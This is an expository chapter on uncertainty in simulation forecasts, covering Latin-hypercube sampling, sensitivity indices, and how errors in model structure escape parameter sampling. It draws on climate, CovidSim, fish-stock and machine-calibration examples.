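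An input distribution doesn't always express how likely forecasters think each value is. *Parameter space exploration of ecological models* (Chalom and Prado, 2015) describes distributions that come from an expert or from field data, but also ones that are just the broadest possible range, used when nobody knows the value. In this last case, uniform draws are a way to search the range. The forecaster may think values near the middle are much more likely than values near the ends, or may have no view. Either way, "95% of runs fell below this level" correctly describes the computer experiment, but it doesn't imply a 95% chance of staying below that level.

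Treating all values as equally likely is also not fully neutral, because the result depends on how the equation is written. Chalom and Prado point out that the logistic equation can be written with different coefficients, such as r/K in place of K. Someone used to that form might spread the draws evenly over 1/K, which measures how strongly crowding slows growth, instead of over K. The limits of 500 and 1,500 stay the same, but half of the draws now have values of K below 750. The average forecast at year 20 drops from 358 to 329, and the top of the 90% envelope drops from 613 to 556.

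The choice of limits can matter much more:

| Input distribution | Central 90% at year 20 |
|---|---|
| r from 0.15 to 0.25, K from 500 to 1,500, both uniform | 180 to 613 |
| The same limits, but uniform in 1/K | 172 to 556 |
| Upper limit on K raised to 3,000 | 192 to 798 |
| r from 0.10 to 0.30 | 83 to 844 |

Raising the upper limit on K also lifts the bottom of the envelope, from 180 to 192. The lowest possible ceiling is still 500, but low ceilings now make up a smaller share of the draws.

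A forecaster who changes an input distribution but not its limits doesn't have to repeat the runs. Helton and Davis describe a method by Iman and Conover that gives each existing run a new weight, based on how probable its combination of slices is under the new distribution. For the five logistic runs, switching to 1/K raises the weight of the run with K = 600 from 20% to 43% and cuts that of the run with K = 1,400 to 8%. The weighted average is 343, compared with 350 before. The average moves in the right direction, but five runs are too few to estimate the size of the change accurately. Reweighting doesn't work for the third and fourth rows of the table, because no run used a ceiling above 1,500 or a growth rate outside the original limits.

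Some forecasts involve both chance and lack of knowledge, and a single envelope would mix them. To keep them separate, the repository analysts calculated a curve for each of their 300 parameter settings, giving the probability of releasing more than any given amount of radioactivity. Each curve accounts for chance, because nobody knows when someone might drill into the site by accident, but it assumes those parameter values are right, so the spread of the 300 curves describes the analysts' uncertainty about the values.

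### How far the edges would move in another sample

A second Latin-hypercube sample of the same size would give a slightly different envelope. The edges usually move more than the average does, because few runs lie near them.

In the logistic example with 100 runs, Latin-hypercube sampling cuts the standard deviation of the estimated average at year 20 from 13.6 to 2.9, but that of the estimated 95th percentile only from about 29 to about 23. Whether a run lands in the top 5% depends on having fast growth and a high ceiling together, so most of the variation in that outcome comes from the interaction between the two, which Latin-hypercube sampling does not reduce. It would take about 6,000 runs to estimate the 95th percentile as precisely as 100 runs estimate the average.

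Comparing separate Latin-hypercube samples shows the sampling error of a percentile, as it does for an average. The repository analysts overlaid the mean and percentile curves from their three samples of 100 and found them quite stable. But three samples are too few to estimate this error precisely. A 95% confidence interval extends 4.30 standard errors either side of the combined estimate with three samples, compared with 2.26 with ten.

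Regulators can also set the number of runs by how far into the tail the results should reach. The US Environmental Protection Agency required enough curves that, at two specified release levels, the highest curve would have at least a 95% chance of exceeding the 99th percentile of all possible curves. If the runs are independent, this means 1 − 0.99^N ≥ 0.95, which requires at least 299 runs. The repository study used 300, although they were not fully independent.

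Agreement between replicates shows only that the sample is large enough. All the replicates use the same simulator and the same input distribution, so an error in either affects them all in the same way.

### Using an emulator to fill in the envelope

When thousands of simulator runs are impractical, the forecaster can fit an emulator to the existing runs and evaluate it thousands of times. This nearly eliminates the sampling error in the percentiles but adds the emulator's own error, which can be largest at the edges of the envelope.

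Fitting the simplest possible emulator, a flat plane in r and K, to the five logistic runs gives

y ≈ 350 + 85a + 26b,

where a and b are the distances of r and K from the middle of their ranges, measured in slices. The plane accounts for 97% of the variance of the five outputs, which looks excellent. At the two extreme corners it predicts 72 and 628, and the simulator gives 145 and 749. Part of the trouble is that a plane with three coefficients will fit five points well almost regardless of the simulator. The plane also has no interaction term, so it can't reproduce how fast growth and a high ceiling reinforce each other.

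It is therefore better to test an emulator on runs not used to fit it, including some near the edges. Many statistical emulators give a variance for each prediction. The forecaster can add the average of these variances to the variance across the predictions, so that the envelope includes uncertainty about what the simulator would have produced.

### Which inputs make the envelope wide

Sensitivity analysis connects the spread of the output to individual inputs. *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models* (Hamis, Stratiev and Powathil, 2019) distinguishes local methods, which change one parameter at a time while the others stay at their calibrated values, from global methods, which change all of them at once. Local results can depend heavily on the values at which the other parameters are held. For example, raising the ceiling from 500 to 1,500 adds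 33 to the stock at year 20 if the growth rate is 0.15, but 373 if it is 0.25.

A Latin-hypercube sample varies all the sampled inputs at once, so the forecaster can estimate global sensitivities from the same runs used for the envelope. The quickest measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the values of an input and of the output and measures how closely the two sets of ranks match, on a scale from −1 to 1. Across the five runs at year 20, the correlation with the output is 0.8 for r and 0.3 for K.

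The ranking of the inputs changes over time. At year 10 the correlations with the stock are 1.0 for r and −0.3 for K, and at year 40 they are −0.3 for r and 1.0 for K. Helton and Davis recommend plotting such coefficients against time for this reason. The negative values are artifacts of the design, since a higher growth rate r or ceiling K never reduces the stock in this simulator. The sampled values of r and K have a rank correlation of −0.3 with each other, so when one input almost entirely determines the stock, the other also has a correlation of −0.3 with the stock.

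Partial rank correlation removes the effect of this kind of chance pairing. It measures how closely an input and the output are related after subtracting the linear effect of the other inputs' ranks from both. At year 20 it is 0.98 for r and 0.94 for K, so the low figure of 0.3 for K came largely from the pairing. The two inputs are not close in importance, even though their partial correlations are. Partial correlation measures how consistent a relationship is once the other inputs are accounted for, so an input with a small but very regular effect can score close to 1.

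Both measures can miss an input whose effect changes direction. In Helton and Davis's example from the repository study, the output was the total pore volume in the repository after a borehole had pierced it. The borehole's permeability ranked tenth by ordinary correlation and fourth by rank correlation, and neither correlation was significant at the 5% level. When the analysts instead divided the range of permeabilities into intervals and compared the outputs between intervals, permeability ranked first in all four tests they tried. A scatterplot of the output against each input is an easy way to catch such cases.

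Sobol' indices measure shares of the variance and don't need the effect to go in one direction. If fⱼ is the separate effect of input j, as in Stein's result on Latin-hypercube sampling, then the first-order index is

Sⱼ = Var fⱼ / Var y.

The first-order index of input j is the share of the output variance that would disappear, on average, if we knew the input's true value. The total index adds every interaction that involves the input. In the logistic example at year 20, the first-order indices are about 0.84 for the growth rate r and 0.11 for the ceiling K, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 5% or so. Learning the exact growth rate would therefore narrow the forecast far more than learning the exact ceiling, a difference that the partial correlations of 0.98 and 0.94 did not show.

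Sobol' indices have drawbacks of their own. Estimating them usually takes an emulator or many more runs than estimating a rank correlation. They have no sign, so they don't show whether raising an input raises or lowers the output. When inputs are correlated, the shares may not sum to the total variance. An input that matters only in rare extremes can have a small index, because those extremes may contribute little to the variance. The indices also depend on the input distributions, so if the forecaster widens the range of K, its share goes up.

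### The MIT climate forecasts

In *Uncertainty Analysis of Climate Change and Policy Response* (2002), Webster, Forest and colleagues used Latin-hypercube sampling to forecast global warming with a simulator that linked the world economy, atmosphere, oceans and ecosystems. They ran it 250 times without any climate policy and 250 times with steadily tightening limits on emissions. They varied the factors behind future emissions, such as productivity growth and energy efficiency, and three properties of the climate: how strongly temperature responds to greenhouse gases, how quickly the deep ocean takes up heat, and how much airborne particles cool the planet.

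The input distributions for emissions came partly from experts and partly from data. For the three climate properties, the team began with expert judgement and gave more weight to combinations that reproduced 20th-century temperatures. This made the properties correlated. For example, a very sensitive climate fits the past only if the ocean takes up heat rapidly, particles cool the climate strongly, or both. The team used Iman and Conover's method to build these correlations into the sample.

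Without a climate policy, median warming between 1990 and 2100 was 2.4°C, and the central 95% of the distribution ran from 1.0 to 4.9°C. With the policy, the median was 1.6°C and the range 0.8 to 3.2°C. Webster and colleagues could sensibly state the results as probabilities, such as a one in forty chance of more than 4.9°C, because the inputs were meant as considered beliefs. They warned that their analysis did not cover all uncertainty about model structure, and that climate models of the time did not simulate abrupt climate change. They also urged caution about the tails, which is reasonable because only about six of the 250 runs lie in the top 2.5%.

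To check how much the expert judgement mattered, the team started from uniform distributions for the climate properties and applied the same temperature data. The 95% range without a policy widened to 0.8–5.5°C.

To separate the sources of the spread, they used a simplified version of the climate model and varied one group of inputs at a time:

| Inputs varied | Standard deviation of warming | Chance of more than 4°C |
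|---|---|---|
| Climate properties only | 0.69°C | 1.2% |
| Emissions only | 0.76°C | 0.6% |
| Both | 1.18°C | 8.4% |

The variances from varying each group of inputs alone add up to only about three quarters of the variance from varying both. Much of the rest is probably interaction, since high emissions cause more warming when the climate is sensitive. The effect is much stronger in the tail, where the chance of warming above 4°C is more than four times the sum of the two separate chances. A forecaster who varied only one group would therefore have badly underestimated the risk of extreme warming.

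Seven years later, the same research programme made 400 Latin-hypercube runs with an upgraded simulator and new input distributions (Sokolov, Stone and colleagues, 2009, *Probabilistic Forecast for 21st Century Climate Based on Uncertainties in Emissions*). The median warming by the last decade of the century, without a policy, was 5.1°C, which is above the top of the earlier 95% range, although the dates compared differ slightly.

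Sokolov and colleagues found no single main cause. One important change was accounting for volcanic eruptions, which had cooled the planet in the late 20th century. To match the observed warming despite that cooling, the simulator needed a more sensitive climate and slower ocean heat uptake. Another important change was a new way of projecting economic growth, which removed many of the low-emission cases. Sampling error can't explain a shift this large, and more runs in 2002 would not have revealed it.

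Even the new envelope depended strongly on measurements of how much the deep ocean had warmed, which scientists disagreed about. The main forecast used the lowest published estimate and gave a 90% range of 3.5 to 7.4°C. With the highest published estimate, the range became 2.7 to 5.7°C and the mean fell from 5.3 to 4.1°C. The team got these alternative figures by rescaling its results instead of repeating all 400 runs. The two ocean estimates differed by at least five times the error stated for either one.

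### The CovidSim study

CovidSim, an epidemic simulator from Imperial College London, helped shape the British government's response to COVID-19 in March 2020. It simulates individual people who meet at home, school, university and work. In 2021, researchers in Amsterdam, London and Poznań published an analysis of how uncertainty about the simulator's parameters affected the predicted number of deaths.

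The CovidSim study used an adaptive grid method instead of Latin-hypercube sampling. CovidSim has 940 input parameters. With help from its developers, the team picked 60 for preliminary tests and kept 19 for the main analysis, giving each a uniform distribution with limits based on data or expert opinion. The adaptive method fits a polynomial emulator to the runs and repeatedly adds new runs in the directions where the emulator's predictions are worst. Inputs that hardly matter get few new values, which makes 19 dimensions manageable. The team did 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios. Both combined social distancing, school and university closures, isolation of suspected cases and household quarantine, but they differed in how easily the virus spread and in how many new intensive-care cases a week triggered distancing and closures. That threshold was 60 in the stricter scenario and 400 in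 the looser one.

In the stricter scenario, the average predicted death toll after 800 days was almost double the 9,500 that the code gave at Imperial's original settings. The distribution also had a long upper tail, with unlikely outcomes five to six times the original prediction. To compare input and output uncertainty, the team divided each standard deviation by the corresponding mean. The ratio averaged 0.20 for the inputs and 0.61 for the predicted deaths, so the simulator roughly tripled the relative uncertainty in this scenario, and it doubled it in the looser one.

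Three of the 19 inputs accounted for about half of the variance in the stricter scenario and two thirds in the looser one, as measured by Sobol' indices. They were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before suspected cases isolated. The first of these mattered mainly at the very start of the epidemic. Interactions between inputs accounted for 10–20% of the variance.

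Neither envelope captured the recorded deaths in Britain well. The stricter scenario clearly predicted too few, and in both scenarios the epidemic took off too late. Imperial's researchers had not presented their original settings as a forecast of the actual death toll, and the team suggested that the epidemic had begun earlier than those settings implied. The starting conditions, the transmissibility of the virus and the intensive-care thresholds were fixed within each scenario, so they could not widen the envelope or have a Sobol' index above zero.

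## Why can parameter sampling not measure errors in the model's structure?

The CovidSim team could have widened its envelope by sampling the starting conditions as well. Errors in the equations are harder to capture by sampling, because every run uses the same equations and an error in them doesn't show up as a difference between runs.

Write M for the model structure. A Latin-hypercube sample estimates the output distribution given M:

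p(y | M) = ∫ p(y | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ.

As runs accumulate, the percentiles of the sample settle at those of p(y | M). A decision-maker usually wants p(y), the uncertainty about the real outcome. If there are several candidate structures, this is

p(y) = Σ p(y | M) p(M),

which also depends on what the other structures predict and how probable each one is. The runs contain neither piece of information.

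Parameter sampling cannot measure structural error because the runs are the same whether or not the simulator's equations match the real system. Suppose two lakes have the same input ranges, but the fish stock grows logistically in one and follows a different law in the other. A logistic simulator gives identical outputs for both, since it uses no other information about the lakes. Its structural error is zero for the first lake but may be large for the second, so no calculation on the runs alone can find the size of the error. The same is true of random sampling, Sobol' sequences and grids. The forecaster needs measurements of the fish stock to tell the lakes apart.

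Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, treats a forecast from one structure as a special case of the sum above, in which that structure has probability 1 and every other has probability 0. Bayes' rule can't correct this, because a structure that starts with probability 0 keeps it whatever the data show. Collecting more data to narrow the parameters doesn't help either. *G-Sim* (2025), a paper on building simulators with language models, warns that when the structure is wrong, the estimated parameter distribution may still converge to one that doesn't reflect the true uncertainty.

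Holding the structure fixed also makes the method informative about parameters. Carslaw, Regayre and colleagues (2026), in *The importance and future development of perturbed parameter ensembles*, argue that climate scientists should make many more of these ensembles, which are sets of runs that vary the parameters of one model. The usual alternative is to compare models from different research centres, but the resulting spread mixes structural differences, parameter uncertainty and natural variability in unknown proportions. They say that perturbed parameter ensembles can cleanly separate structural from parameter uncertainty.

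A single ensemble can show how uncertainty in the parameters affects the forecast, but not how much error comes from the model's structure. To learn about structural error, the forecaster needs runs from models with other structures, or observations that no parameter setting can match. For example, Bower and colleagues searched 16 parameters of one version of their galaxy simulator. They deliberately left out another version that treated star formation and gas cooling differently, so their search could not show how much those choices mattered.

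### The same settings in a different equation

The logistic example shows how large the missing part can be. Gompertz growth is another standard description of a stock that starts small and levels off at a ceiling:

y(t) = K exp[ln(10/K) e^(−bt)].

*A likelihood-based framework for simultaneously learning both noise and growth dynamics* (Crossley and Baker, 2026) uses the logistic and Gompertz equations as test cases because they produce similar S-shaped curves from different assumptions about crowding. In the logistic equation, growth per unit of stock is r(1 − y/K), which falls linearly as the stock y rises. In the Gompertz equation it is b ln(K/y), which falls much faster while the stock is small.

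The rate b doesn't mean the same thing as r, so using the same numbers for both would be unfair. *A Symmetry-based Framework for Model Selection of Coral Reef Population Growth Models* (2023) illustrates the difference with data on a recovering reef. The fitted growth timescale was 712 days with the Gompertz equation and 400 days with the logistic. A fairer comparison gives both curves the same starting stock, ceiling and initial growth rate, which requires

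b = r(1 − 10/K) / ln(K/10).

With r = 0.2 and K = 1,000, b is about 0.043. When the stock reaches 100, growth per unit of stock is still 91% of its initial value in the logistic equation, but only 50% in the Gompertz equation. At year 5, the logistic equation gives a stock of 27 and the Gompertz equation gives 24, a difference that a rough fish survey might not detect. At year 20, they give 355 and 142.

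Running the five-run design through both equations gives these stocks at year 20:

| Run | r | K | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 1,000 | 199 | 99 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 1,400 | 292 | 127 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 600 | 288 | 125 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 1,200 | 488 | 175 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 800 | 485 | 181 |

The two sets of runs don't overlap, although the ranges of possible outputs do. Over the full input ranges, the logistic equation can give anything from 145 to 749 and the Gompertz equation anything from 79 to 234. About 78% of logistic outputs are higher than any Gompertz output.

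If the real stock followed the Gompertz equation, with r and K somewhere in the stated ranges, the logistic simulator's central 90% envelope, 180 to 613, would contain the outcome only about 18% of the time. A million logistic runs would estimate the limits of that envelope more precisely, but the 18% would barely change.

The choice between such equations also arises with real data. Murphy, Jaafari and Dobrovolny (2016), in *Differences in predictions of ODE models of tumor growth*, fitted seven growth equations, including these two, to the first seven measurements of a human tumour growing in mice. All seven equations fitted reasonably well, but their predictions diverged after the seventh measurement. The equation with the closest fit did not best predict the next seven measurements.

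### Splitting the variance

If a forecaster has runs from several structures and gives each structure a probability, the law of total variance divides the overall spread in two:

Var(y) = E[Var(y | M)] + Var(E[y | M]).

The first term is the average variance within a structure, which comes from the parameters when the simulators are deterministic. The second is the variance between the structures' average forecasts. A forecaster who uses only one structure assumes the second term is zero without measuring it.

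In the example, the five logistic runs have a mean of 350 and a variance of about 13,440 (dividing by the number of runs). The Gompertz runs have a mean of 142 and a variance of about 1,000. With equal weights, the average variance within a structure is about 7,220. The overall mean is 246, and each structure's mean is about 104 away from it. Squaring the unrounded distance gives a variance between structures of about 10,890. The total variance is therefore about 18,110, and about 60% of it comes from the difference between structures.

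The share depends heavily on the weights and on which structures are in the list. The last row below adds a Richards equation, a generalisation of the other two, set so that its curve lies between theirs:

| Structures and weights | Mean | Standard deviation | Structural share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic only | 350 | 116 | 0%, by assumption |
| Logistic 90%, Gompertz 10% | 329 | 127 | 24% |
| Logistic 50%, Gompertz 50% | 246 | 135 | 60% |
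| Logistic, Gompertz and Richards, one third each | 247 | 117 | 53% |

Adding the third equation reduced both the standard deviation and the structural share, although nobody had learned anything new about the stock. The top and bottom rows have almost the same standard deviation, but their means differ by more than 100. Readers therefore can't tell from the width of a range whether the forecaster considered more than one structure.

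Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance* that, in general, the structural share of the predictive variance depends on how many models the forecaster includes, how similar they are, and the probabilities assigned to the models and their parameters. A small structural share may only mean that the forecaster chose similar models.

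More runs improve the calculation for a given list and given weights. Five runs understate the variance within each equation, and with very many runs the 60% and 24% in the table would converge to about 54% and 20%. But the gap between those two limits comes entirely from the choice of weights, which more runs cannot determine.

Weights for competing models can sometimes come from data. Draper reanalysed the evidence available the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 to estimate how likely the rubber seals in the booster rockets were to erode at the forecast launch temperature of 31°F. None of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F. Draper compared six statistical models. Five gave almost the same curve over the temperatures already flown but different answers at 31°F. The sixth assumed that temperature had no effect, and the data left it with almost no weight.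 The three leading models had weights of 28% to 30% each.

Differences between the models accounted for about 30% of the variance in the estimated probability of erosion. An earlier analysis with a single model had put that probability between 0.5 and 1, with 90% confidence. Averaging over the six models widened the interval from 0.5–1 to 0.33–1. The risk was unacceptable in both analyses, so including structural uncertainty would not have changed the right decision.

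Using more models does not guarantee that the range will include the actual outcome. In 1980, Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum used ten economic models to forecast oil prices. Under the group's main scenario, the differences between the models implied a 90% range of about $27 to $51 a barrel for 1986. The actual price was about $13. Draper later repeated the calculation with all 12 of the group's scenarios for inputs such as supply and demand, and added an allowance for error in each model's prediction. About 40% of the variance came from differences between scenarios, 40% from differences between models and 20% from the added allowance. The resulting distribution was much wider, but its 1st percentile was about $14, still slightly above the actual price.

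The law of total variance covers only the models on the list. A forecaster might reserve some probability for "other", but the formula requires a mean and a variance for every entry, and nobody can calculate these for a model nobody has thought of. Draper considers how much probability to reserve and where to put it, and concludes that the problem "has no solution".

### Turning structure into parameters

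The line between structure and parameters is arguably arbitrary. A programmer can add a setting that changes the equations, and a Latin-hypercube sample can then vary it like any other input. Draper acknowledges that the same model can often be divided into structure and parameters in more than one way.

In the simplest version, the forecaster adds a switch, an input s that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The program uses the logistic equation when s is below 0.5 and the Gompertz equation otherwise, so a ten-run Latin-hypercube sample uses each equation exactly five times. The first-order Sobol' index of s is by definition the structural share from the law of total variance.

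An exponent can also cover the cases in between. In the Richards equation, growth per unit of stock is c(1 − (y/K)^ν). Setting ν = 1 gives the logistic equation, and as ν approaches 0 the curve approaches the Gompertz one, provided that c changes so as to keep the initial growth rate the same. With r = 0.2 and K = 1,000, the stock at year 20 is:

| ν | Stock at year 20 |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 (Gompertz) | 142 |
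| 0.5 | 251 |
| 1 (logistic) | 355 |
| 2 | 465 |

Draper prefers continuous expansions like this one where they are possible, because they cover all the structures between the named ones.

DeGennaro, Urban and colleagues (2018), in *Model Structural Inference Using Local Dynamic Operators*, apply the idea to fluid simulators. They write the change at each point in space as a weighted sum of many simple terms, such as nearby values and their products. Each set of weights defines a different equation, so varying the weights explores structures that no research group has programmed. They present this as an advantage over comparing existing models, which cover only a few plausible structures.

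The number of weights grows quickly. A simulator with three variables and a neighbourhood of five grid points needs 136 weights per variable to include every term up to second order, or 408 in all. DeGennaro and colleagues use prior knowledge of the physics, such as conservation of energy, to reduce the number.

Encoding structure in this way is an improvement because alternatives that would otherwise be left out now affect the envelope, and sensitivity analysis can show how much they matter. But the enlarged family is itself a structure, M′, and the sample now estimates p(y | M′). Every Richards curve in the example climbs smoothly from 10 towards one constant ceiling, so no value of ν produces a disease in year 12 or a ceiling that falls as the lake becomes polluted. The fluid method likewise assumes that the change at a point depends only on nearby values, and that the same rule holds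 everywhere and at all times. The two-lakes argument therefore applies to M′ just as it did to M.

The forecaster must also choose input distributions for the new settings. If ν varies between 0 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, the middle case alone can reach 465 instead of 355. Early measurements may not help much with this choice, because the curves differ little in the first few years.

A family of models flexible enough to include everything has too many free numbers to estimate from data. Draper shows this with a sequence of ten yes-or-no observations. A completely general model has to give a probability to each of the 2¹⁰ possible sequences, which takes 1,023 free numbers, too many to estimate from ten observations. Each extra observation roughly doubles that number, so collecting more data doesn't help. The usual assumption that the observations are independent and share one probability reduces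 the free numbers to one. So any workable analysis has to give zero probability to most conceivable models.

### When a wide range covers the truth for the wrong reason

Parameters can also compensate for structural error without anyone intending it. Suppose again that the stock really follows the Gompertz equation, and that a cautious forecaster using the logistic simulator widens the range of r from 0.15–0.25 to 0.10–0.30. The central 90% envelope at year 20 becomes 83 to 844 and would contain the real outcome more than 99% of the time, up from 18%.

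The wider range of r works because a slower logistic curve can match Gompertz growth on any one date. If a real stock follows the Gompertz equation with r = 0.2 and K = 1,000, the logistic simulator with the same K matches it at year 5 with r = 0.18, at year 20 with r = 0.14 and at year 40 with r = 0.11. All three values lie in the wider range, so the envelope contains the stock on each of these dates. But no logistic curve with constant r and K passes through all three points.

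Better information can then make the forecast worse. Suppose careful measurements of the young stock correctly show that its initial growth matches r = 0.2. Measuring r would have been the natural choice after a sensitivity analysis, since r accounts for most of the variance. The forecaster fixes r at 0.2, and the logistic envelope at year 20 shrinks to 264–402, which excludes the real stock of 142.

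When researchers fit a simulator to data, a parameter can also take an unrealistic value to compensate for an error in the equation. *Metastasis Initiation Precedes Detection of Primary Cancer* reports Gompertz fits to four secondary tumours in a cancer patient. Three of the tumours were growing almost exponentially, and their best-fitting ceilings on volume were between about 10^296 and 10^307 cubic centimetres, far more than the volume of the observable universe. These ceilings had no biological meaning and only made the Gompertz equation imitate an exponential one. Fitted ceilings can also be too low. *Population modeling of tumor growth curves and the reduced Gompertz model* rejected the logistic equation for several kinds of animal tumour because the fitted ceilings were unrealistically small.

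A parameter that compensates for a structural fault is easy to notice when its fitted value is implausible, but harder to notice when the value stays within its plausible range. *Diagnosis of model-structural errors with a sliding time-window Bayesian analysis* (2021) notes that parameters lose their physical meaning when they compensate in this way. If a forecaster takes the input range for a new study from such fits, that range partly reflects faults in the old simulator. The resulting forecast range then mixes parameter and structural uncertainty, even though the forecaster varied only parameters.

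*CLUBB-SILHS* (2017), the documentation of a cloud and turbulence scheme for atmospheric models, describes how to use this compensation as a warning of structural faults. The modeller fits the parameters separately to two data sets. If no single value of a parameter suits both, the model's structure must have a related fault. In the fish example, the drop in the growth rate from 0.18 to 0.11 would be such a warning.

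A sparse parameter sample can also make a sound structure look faulty. If no run matches the observations, the design may have missed a parameter setting that would. *Evaluating Catchment Models as Multiple Working Hypotheses* (2020), on models of how rain becomes river flow, found that insufficient parameter sampling distorted judgements about both a model's accuracy and the processes it represented. It warns against relying on large Latin-hypercube samples without considering where in the parameter space the good solutions lie. Carslaw and colleagues caution against adding processes to correct an error that a thorough search of the existing parameters might have removed.

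Carslaw and colleagues also report that the parameter uncertainty of one climate model can be about as large as the spread across many models. Ranges of equal width are not necessarily interchangeable, because they can have different centres, as the logistic-only and three-equation forecasts did, and can change differently when new evidence is added.

A forecaster may still widen a parameter range as a rough allowance for structural error. The widened range then no longer shows what the forecaster believes about the parameter, and a later measurement of that parameter is not a good reason to remove the allowance.

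## What can observations reveal about the missing model error?

A forecaster who widens a parameter range to allow for structural error is guessing how much to widen it. Measurements of the real system can replace some of the guesswork, because the forecaster can subtract the simulator's output from each measurement and examine the difference. Some of that difference may be structural error, but some may come from wrong parameter values or from the measuring instrument, and these causes are hard to separate.

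### The discrepancy equation

Kennedy and O'Hagan's method from 2001 splits each measurement into three parts:

z(x) = f(x, θ*) + δ(x) + ε.

Here z(x) is the instrument's reading under the known conditions x, such as a date. The term f(x, θ*) is the simulator's output at the best parameter values, θ*. The discrepancy δ(x) is the difference between the real system and that output, and ε is the measurement error.

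Many analysts leave out the discrepancy δ and treat a measurement as the simulator's best output plus independent noise. Wilkinson, in *Bayesian Calibration of Expensive Multivariate Computer Experiments*, warns that this can cause serious errors, and that assuming larger noise is a poor substitute for δ. Measurement errors usually vary at random between readings, and their size is known from the instrument's accuracy. Discrepancy persists, so a simulator that is too high in year 10 will probably be too high in year 11, and more readings will not average the error away.

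The fish stock shows how discrepancy can grow. If the real stock follows the Gompertz equation with r = 0.2 and K = 1,000, a logistic simulator with the same values has a discrepancy of about −2 fish at year 5 and −213 at year 20.

Nobody knows the shape of δ in advance, so Kennedy and O'Hagan represent it with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. Its defining property is that the curve's values at any chosen set of points have a joint normal distribution. The analyst chooses an average curve, usually zero everywhere, and a rule for how strongly nearby values go together. A common rule is

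Cov(δ(x), δ(x′)) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / ℓ²),

where σ is the typical size of the discrepancy and ℓ sets how quickly it can change. With ℓ = 5 years, the discrepancies at years 4 and 5 have a correlation of 0.96, and those at years 5 and 20 have a correlation of about 0.0001.

Bayes' rule then gives more weight to curves that agree with the measurements. Near the measured points, the plausible curves lie close together. Far from those points, the distribution returns to the one the analyst assumed at the start, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ.

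### The simple machine

In 2014, Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan tested this approach on a machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator is y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency. The real machine loses some work to friction and produces 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). At very low effort the losses vanish and the curve's slope is 0.65, so β has a true physical value of 0.65 even though the simulator is wrong.

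O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, reports what happens when the analyst ignores discrepancy and fits β to noisy measurements. Each estimate has its standard deviation beside it:

| Measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
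| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

The real curve bends downwards, so the best-fitting straight line is less steep than the curve is at the start. More measurements determine that line's slope more precisely but don't bring it closer to the true value of 0.65, so the analyst becomes more confident in a wrong estimate. In the middle column, the true value is 3 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and 6.6 with 91. The estimate also depends on where the measurements were taken.

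Adding a zero-mean Gaussian process for δ makes the estimate of β much less certain, which is an improvement. Extra data no longer make the overconfidence worse. But the estimate still misses 0.65, because any value of β can reproduce the machine perfectly if δ(x) equals the real output minus βx. For example:

- If β is 0.65, the discrepancy falls steadily from zero to −0.43 at an effort of 4.
- If β is 0.565, the discrepancy is about +0.05 at an effort of 2 and −0.09 at an effort of 4.

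Both combinations give exactly the same work at every effort, so no measurement of work can distinguish between them. The parameter and the discrepancy are confounded, and which combination is more probable depends on the prior assumptions. A Gaussian process prior centred on zero makes the second more probable because its discrepancy is smaller.

Better prior knowledge can distinguish between explanations that fit the data equally well. Friction takes nothing away at zero effort and more as effort rises, so the analyst can require that δ and its slope are both zero at x = 0 and that δ is falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. The zero-slope condition is especially useful because it makes β the initial slope of the real curve, which measurements at low effort can estimate. According to *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022), such conditions on the slope of the discrepancy are strong and hard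 to obtain. An engineer may know which way friction bends a curve, but experts may not agree on even the sign of the error in a simulator of a forest or an economy.

Without such knowledge, calibration finds the true value only in narrow circumstances. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) gives two for Kennedy and O'Hagan's method: there is no discrepancy, or the discrepancy averages zero over x and is independent of the parameters. *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (2015) describes a standard way around the problem, which is to redefine the "true" parameter as the one that brings the simulator closest to the data. That is reasonable for a tuning parameter with no physical meaning, but it would make the machine's "true" efficiency 0.565 over one range of efforts and 0.529 over another.

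### Interpolation and extrapolation

Confounding does little harm to interpolation, that is, to forecasts for conditions within the range of the measurements. The data determine the combined effect, βx + δ(x), even though they leave β and δ individually uncertain. In the machine example, with measurements at efforts up to 4, the prediction at an effort of 1.5 improves as measurements accumulate.

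A prediction at an effort of 6 is extrapolation, and more measurements below 4 barely improve it. O'Hagan found the prediction at 6 acceptable, but predictions got worse at higher efforts. Far beyond the data, the Gaussian process adds only its assumed spread, so the forecast is the calibrated simulator's output with a wider margin, which may still be too narrow.

Knowing the true parameter would not solve this. At an effort of 6, the real machine produces 3.0 units of work. The simulator gives 3.4 with the best-fitting β of 0.565 and 3.9 with the true β of 0.65. As with the fish stock's growth rate, a more accurate parameter can make the forecast worse when the equation is wrong.

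A second example of O'Hagan's is closer to a typical forecasting problem. An object heats up in a hot medium, then cools as the medium cools, and the analyst wants to know when its temperature will peak and how high it will get. The simulator has the right general shape but the wrong equation for cooling. With 91 measurements each time and no discrepancy term, it gave these answers:

| Period of the measurements | Time of peak | Peak temperature |
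|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 5.00 ± 0.47 | 19.4 ± 1.6 |
| 0.2 to 2 | 3.61 ± 0.13 | 14.8 ± 0.4 |
| 0.4 to 4 | 2.52 ± 0.04 | 11.85 ± 0.08 |
| Real values | 2.24 | 12.17 |

The first two sets of measurements ended before the peak. Forecasts based on them put the peak much too late and much too high, and their margins of error excluded the true values. The third set covered the peak, but the estimated peak time was still 7 standard deviations from the real one.

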